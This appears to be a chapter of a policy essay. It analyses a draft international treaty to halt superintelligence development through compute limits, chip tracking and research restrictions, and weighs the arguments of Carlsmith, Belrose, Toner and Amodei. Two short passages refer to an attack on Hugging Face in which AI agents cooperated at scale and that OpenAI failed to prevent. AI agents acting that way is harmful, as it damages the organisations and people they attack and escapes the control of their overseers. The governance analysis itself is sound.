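California can regulate the companies that work in California, but a developer in another country could carry on. This gap is serious for anyone who thinks superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, could kill everybody wherever it is built. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to close the gap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, somebody else would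 catch up in a couple of years.

The treaty's goal is that nobody builds superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Enforcing this one-sentence goal may require an authority to direct much more than the building of superintelligence, even though it looks like a narrow prevention goal.

### Where to draw the line

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability no inspector can safely test for. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they concede that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft therefore also bans activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, and it presumes that anyone who trains a model in breach of its limits is trying to build superintelligence.

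The treaty has to stop developers some distance short of a danger point that nobody can locate, whereas a ban on a poison targets a substance that has already killed. A regulator who does not know how much pollution kills fish has a similar problem, and so sets the limit far below any level yet measured. The larger the safety margin, the more harmless work the treaty forbids.

| What the draft restricts | Main rule | What the authority must know | Whom it must direct |
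|---|---|---|---|
| Training | None above 10^24 operations, and none above 10^22 without approval | The size, code, data and methods of each training run | Developers, including many far from the frontier |
| Chip clusters | Clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips only in declared facilities | Where the world's AI chips are | Data centres, and anyone with about $500,000 worth of chips |
| Chip production | No new AI chips without tracking from factory to data centre | What each factory makes and who receives it | Chipmakers and their suppliers |
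| Chip use | Constant monitoring, and no power for chips that inspectors cannot check | Whether chips are training a new model or running an old one | Data centre operators |
| Research | None that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train | What researchers are working on and where it might lead | Researchers, teachers, publishers, funders and chip designers |

The treaty would ban training above a hundredth of California's compute threshold, whereas California mostly asks developers for documents. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the treaty's limit. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. Once inspectors are inside a data centre, checking compute totals takes little judgement.

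The rules for medium-sized training runs would require regulators to know more. Before starting a run, a developer would have to show the treaty's technical body all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list.

The rule on clusters follows from the rule on training. Sixteen H100 chips running at half capacity, in a low-precision number format, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore train a medium-sized model in secret, but training a forbidden one would be very slow.

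But inspectors may not be able to find every cluster the treaty covers. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to locate from its size and power consumption, and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. To find the smaller sites, governments would need local knowledge, which they would have to get from sales records, police work, and technicians willing to talk. Some of the people who have this knowledge would want to hide it.

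The concentration reply is strongest for chip production. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, two or three companies dominate the memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes a machine needed to produce the best chips. An authority could count chips at these factories much as governments counted CFCs, although China is building its own supply chain.

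Monitoring how people use the chips can also be fairly simple. With 2025 methods, training a new model required chips to exchange far more data than running an existing one. If the cables between chips were slow, people could therefore run a chatbot but not train its successor, and inspectors would not have to read any conversations.

This works only if running existing models is safe. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that models did not clearly seem able to advance superintelligence much through their own research. Models had become far more capable by late 2026. If a model can do useful AI research, the authority has to know what people are asking it to do, a much larger task than counting chips. The draft's commentary warns that such monitoring might become impossible if governments wait too long.

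### Restricting ideas

Controls on chips become less effective as developers learn to train the same model with less computation. If the amount needed falls threefold each year, 16 chips that need two years to train a model today could train an equally capable one in 81 days two years from now. A single advance can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven. A wholly different approach to AI might need few or no specialised chips. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make the halt last.

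The treaty's restrictions are meant to be narrow. Work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate models could continue, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and safety evaluations. But nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research on general-purpose AI, and the restrictions would also cover the design of more efficient AI chips.

Somebody would have to decide which research projects to allow. A method that helps a medical model learn from fewer scans might also help a general model learn from less text. The researcher may not know this when she begins, and neither would the official who reads her proposal. The authority lacks facts about chips that other people have, but to judge research it may need facts that do not exist until somebody has done the work. This was Wildavsky's point about trial and error.

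The number of people to watch depends on how much work counts as dangerous. Scher and colleagues think that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development and that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, the most relevant hardware companies have around a million employees, and tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI. The governments could interview several thousand researchers, keep track of their jobs and protect those who report violations. They could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet nuclear scientists after the Cold War. But a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach to AI, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that intelligence agencies could miss them.

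The scope reply therefore weakens as the treaty extends from chips to research. The goal stays the same, but the authority has to supervise part of a science, including more people and equipment as that science progresses.

### The case for being able to stop

In a 2026 essay on what he calls "capability restraint", Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, defended the ability to stop AI development. He argues that making AI safe may take more time than a race allows, and that anyone who accepts this possibility but opposes every form of restraint has no plan for that case except to die. He therefore wants governments to build the capacity for restraint now, even if they have not decided to use it.

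Carlsmith uses a simple model to argue that a country could have reason to stop even if its rival might continue. In the model, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if the country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both hold back.

Suppose your government gives extinction a value of 0, a world the rival leads 40, a shared world 70 and a world it leads itself 100. If the rival races and wins, the expected value is 40 per cent of 40, or 16. If your government races and wins, the expected value is 50 per cent of 100, or 50. So your government does better to race if the rival races. If the rival holds back, racing is still worth 50, but holding back is worth 90 per cent of 70, or 63, so your government does better to hold back too.

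The result depends on how each government values the outcomes. A government that valued the shared world at only 50 would get 45 from holding back and would race no matter what its rival did. So would a government that did not believe in the danger. But if the values are closer to those in the first example, each country wants to stop as long as it is confident that the other has stopped. Their problem is then largely one of knowledge, and inspections can help to solve it.

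Chips make such confidence easier because training at the frontier requires expensive, specialised equipment from a few suppliers. Algorithms are much harder to monitor. Carlsmith compares the problem with the convention banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for many years despite that convention, because nobody had an effective way to check. He thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret AI research anywhere would itself be frightening. He guesses that a large coalition that controlled chips could stop dangerous development for at least a few years, and perhaps considerably longer, but he doubts that a halt could last for decades.

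### Forbidding and approving

A few years are valuable only if people use them well. Carlsmith thinks they should go mainly to research on making AI safe, much of which AI systems would do themselves. He therefore wants rules that let this research continue and eventually allow developers to proceed. He calls stopping development "red-lighting" and approving it "green-lighting".

An inspector enforcing a ban needs to know whether a training run exceeded a fixed number of operations. He does not have to understand the model, and he can be equally strict with everyone. Weitzman's case for hard limits applies here because, when harm rises steeply, a regulator can enforce a fixed limit without knowing what the limit costs each firm.

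To approve a more capable model, an authority needs to know what that model could do and whether the methods that kept earlier models under control will work on it. The authority also needs to know how much safer another year of research would make the model, and whether a secret project would catch up in the meantime. The developer has only some of this information.

Even with good answers, the authority would have to make a moral choice. Carlsmith assumes that threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of destroying civilisation's future, and that safe superintelligence would remove them. On that basis, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from superintelligence by more than 0.1 percentage points. But about 0.75 per cent of people alive today die each year, and safe superintelligence might have saved them. If only the survival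 of people alive today counts, the delay has to lower the risk by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile.

Suppose a year of safety research would cut the risk from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. An authority that cares most about future generations should wait, while one that counts only living people should go ahead, even if they agree on every scientific fact. Bostrom, who wrote the paper on ubiquitous surveillance, argued in 2026 that the interests of people now alive generally justify a delay of at most a few years. An authority deciding when to lift the ban therefore faces Thierer's question about whose values to follow.

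Countries also find it harder to share the evidence needed for approval than the evidence needed for a ban. Within one country, a regulator can read a company's secrets and keep them from its competitors. America's aviation regulator, for example, certifies aircraft but doesn't build them, so it is neutral between manufacturers. Carlsmith sees no equally neutral body between the United States and China. If an American company had to prove that its next model was safe, Chinese members of the reviewing body might learn how to build it. That knowledge could speed up an illicit project and shorten the delay that the halt was meant to provide.

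The draft treaty lets inspectors examine code but forbids them to take data away. This prevents copying, but an expert can still remember the ideas she sees. The countries could share all their methods openly, but the leading country would give up its advantage. Carlsmith also suggests that AI might help check a safety case without revealing everything in it, but nobody has shown that rival governments would trust such a system.

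Scher and colleagues say much less about approval than about stopping. They suggest that countries might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have had years of success, experts agree that the methods work, and governments can prevent misuse, but they leave the details open. This is defensible, since working out how to restart is less urgent if the next model could kill everyone. Carlsmith accepts that a treaty containing only prohibitions might be worth having if the danger is extreme and anything more complicated would take too long to negotiate. But he expects fewer countries to join a treaty that offers no way to resume development, and thinks that a halt with no safety research would waste the extra time.

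### Who would hold the power

Parts of the draft treaty support Thierer's warning that planners of AI safety will drift towards authoritarian schemes. An executive council, initially of only the United States and China, would set policy and could amend the treaty by agreement between its members. Other countries could only recommend amendments. A member country with credible evidence that a facility was being used to develop superintelligence could, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb it, even if it belonged to a country that never signed the treaty.

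The two leading powers, the United States and China, would have less to fear from the treaty's inspectors than smaller countries would. An inspection of a suspected secret site needs the consent of the whole council, so either power could block an inspection of itself, but a smaller country would have no veto. Each power would still have its intelligence agencies and could act on its own.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, and they propose to limit abuse through narrow powers, shared control and transparency. They think the alternative is worse. They argue that if a company builds superintelligence and manages to control it, perhaps one to ten people would command the most powerful technology in history. They point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research.

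This answer is strong for someone who expects superintelligence soon, because power will then be concentrated with or without a treaty. It is much weaker for someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible, because the treaty would create a powerful authority to prevent a danger that might never arrive. How people judge the treaty's political risks therefore depends heavily on their technical forecasts, and the treaty's inspectors could not settle disagreements about those forecasts.

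Carlsmith takes the danger seriously, but one of his main worries about restraint is that it could concentrate power. International rules would have to overcome very strong commercial and military incentives, so he expects them to be more intrusive than existing arms control. He is most concerned about plans in which one country or coalition uses AI to gain military supremacy and then imposes limits on everyone else. He also thinks safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit that a halt could cost democracies their lead over authoritarian states. His suggestions include dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. An expiry date limits abuse, but a country that wants to cheat would know how long it has to wait.

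### Learning during a halt

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose made an objection closer to Wildavsky's. She wrote that people rarely get a complex system right the first time, so safety researchers need to test their methods and correct what goes wrong. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to models no more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and she thought developers could already align such models fairly well. She also predicted that a pause would push research underground or to countries with laxer rules, and that AI might later advance in a sudden jump that left one or a few systems with immense power.

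Governments did not impose the pause she feared, and developers built much more capable models. The attack on Hugging Face supports her argument in one respect, because researchers limited to GPT-4 could hardly have seen agents cooperate on that scale. But working with capable models was not enough to make them safe, since OpenAI saw early signs of trouble and still failed to prevent the attack.

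Her argument is also weaker against a halt today than against one in 2023. The draft treaty would let researchers keep studying existing models, which now include many far beyond GPT-4. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing AI development, says researchers can already learn a huge amount about alignment from the best models available. It also says nobody can easily rule out that a modest increase in scale would produce a catastrophically dangerous model. If both claims are right, the next model would add less to safety than the last few did and would carry more risk.

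Part of the objection still holds. Researchers often test a safety method by training a model with it, but the treaty would limit how much they could retrain existing models and would allow only approved techniques in medium-sized training runs. A method that makes a model better at following instructions may also make it more useful, so officials might classify it as forbidden progress. And if the fatal failures appear only in models more capable than today's, studying today's models will not reveal them. Scher and colleagues would reply that nobody would recover from those failures.

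Carlsmith agrees that progress could build up during a halt and then suddenly overwhelm a society that had not adapted to it. Restricting research partly addresses this danger, because methods that nobody has developed cannot be put to use when the halt ends. But it also gives officials more control over science, and Belrose would oppose even a successful global pause because she thinks the government needed to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. A defender of the treaty can therefore answer either of her objections, the sudden jump or the tyranny, only by making the other stronger.

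Toner tries to preserve open-ended experimentation without ignoring the worst cases. She uses Postrel's five features of rules that suit a changing society. Such rules let people act on their own knowledge, apply to simple units that people can combine freely, allow enforceable commitments, protect criticism and competition, and leave room for competing sets of more detailed rules. Toner thinks transparency, whistleblower protection and independent audits fit this description. She also values openly released models, with some precaution before developers release the most capable ones.

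The draft treaty protects whistleblowers generously, with asylum if necessary, and makes commitments easier to enforce. But a list of approved techniques stops researchers from acting on what only they know, and a ban on publication stops others from criticising or building on their work. Toner questions whether such measures are necessary. She suspects that few inventions are certain to destroy civilisation and that the danger of many others depends on how society handles them, so people should not design every rule for the worst kind. Scher and colleagues would put superintelligence among the worst. They doubt society could adapt in time to technologies that make attacks easy and defence nearly impossible.

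Toner says she does not have a solution, but her approach suggests judging a treaty by how much experimentation it still allows and whether people could later resume what it stopped. Limits on very large computing clusters do well by that test, because they don't affect most users and researchers and a government could lift them in a day. Restrictions on research do badly, because a field that loses its teachers and journals may take many years to recover.

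### Slowing down instead of stopping

The best-known proposals of 2026 were less demanding. "Pacing the Frontier", the letter that AI company employees signed in September, called for a slower pace. The signatures are good evidence that worry about speed extends well beyond the industry's critics. But a government cannot learn from them how much slower development should be, and an engineer who can see that her own company is rushing may know no better than anyone else what speed is right for the world.

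Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* is more specific. It proposes embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Each step requires more agreement than the last. A company can admit evaluators on its own. To coordinate their pace, companies need to know what their competitors are training, and they may need a government's permission, because competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. Cooperation between countries faces the same problems of trust and secrecy as the treaty.

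An authority would have much less to do under Amodei's plan than under the draft treaty. Nobody would have to find every cluster of 17 chips or decide which mathematics a researcher may publish. If developers slowed down together and used the time for safety research, they would also keep working with capable models, which Belrose thought essential.

But pacing has a milder form of the approval problem, because companies that agree to slow down must still decide when each next step is safe enough, and they have a financial interest in the answer. They also cannot stop a company that refuses to join. A ban set at a fixed number of operations is cruder, but violations are easier to detect.

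Scher and colleagues concede that no government is ready to accept their treaty, so they propose building up to it in stages, starting with measures that make each country's activities more visible to the others. By the autumn of 2026, talks between the United States and China were roughly at the start of that process. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

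The governments planned their next exchange for November at the latest, and in December 2026 the dialogue was only about three months old. An incident channel could be useful even without a treaty. If agents from one country attack a company in the other, a quick message could keep the other government from mistaking an accident for an act of war. But to send it, the first government would have to know whose agents they were, and even OpenAI was slow to discover that in July.
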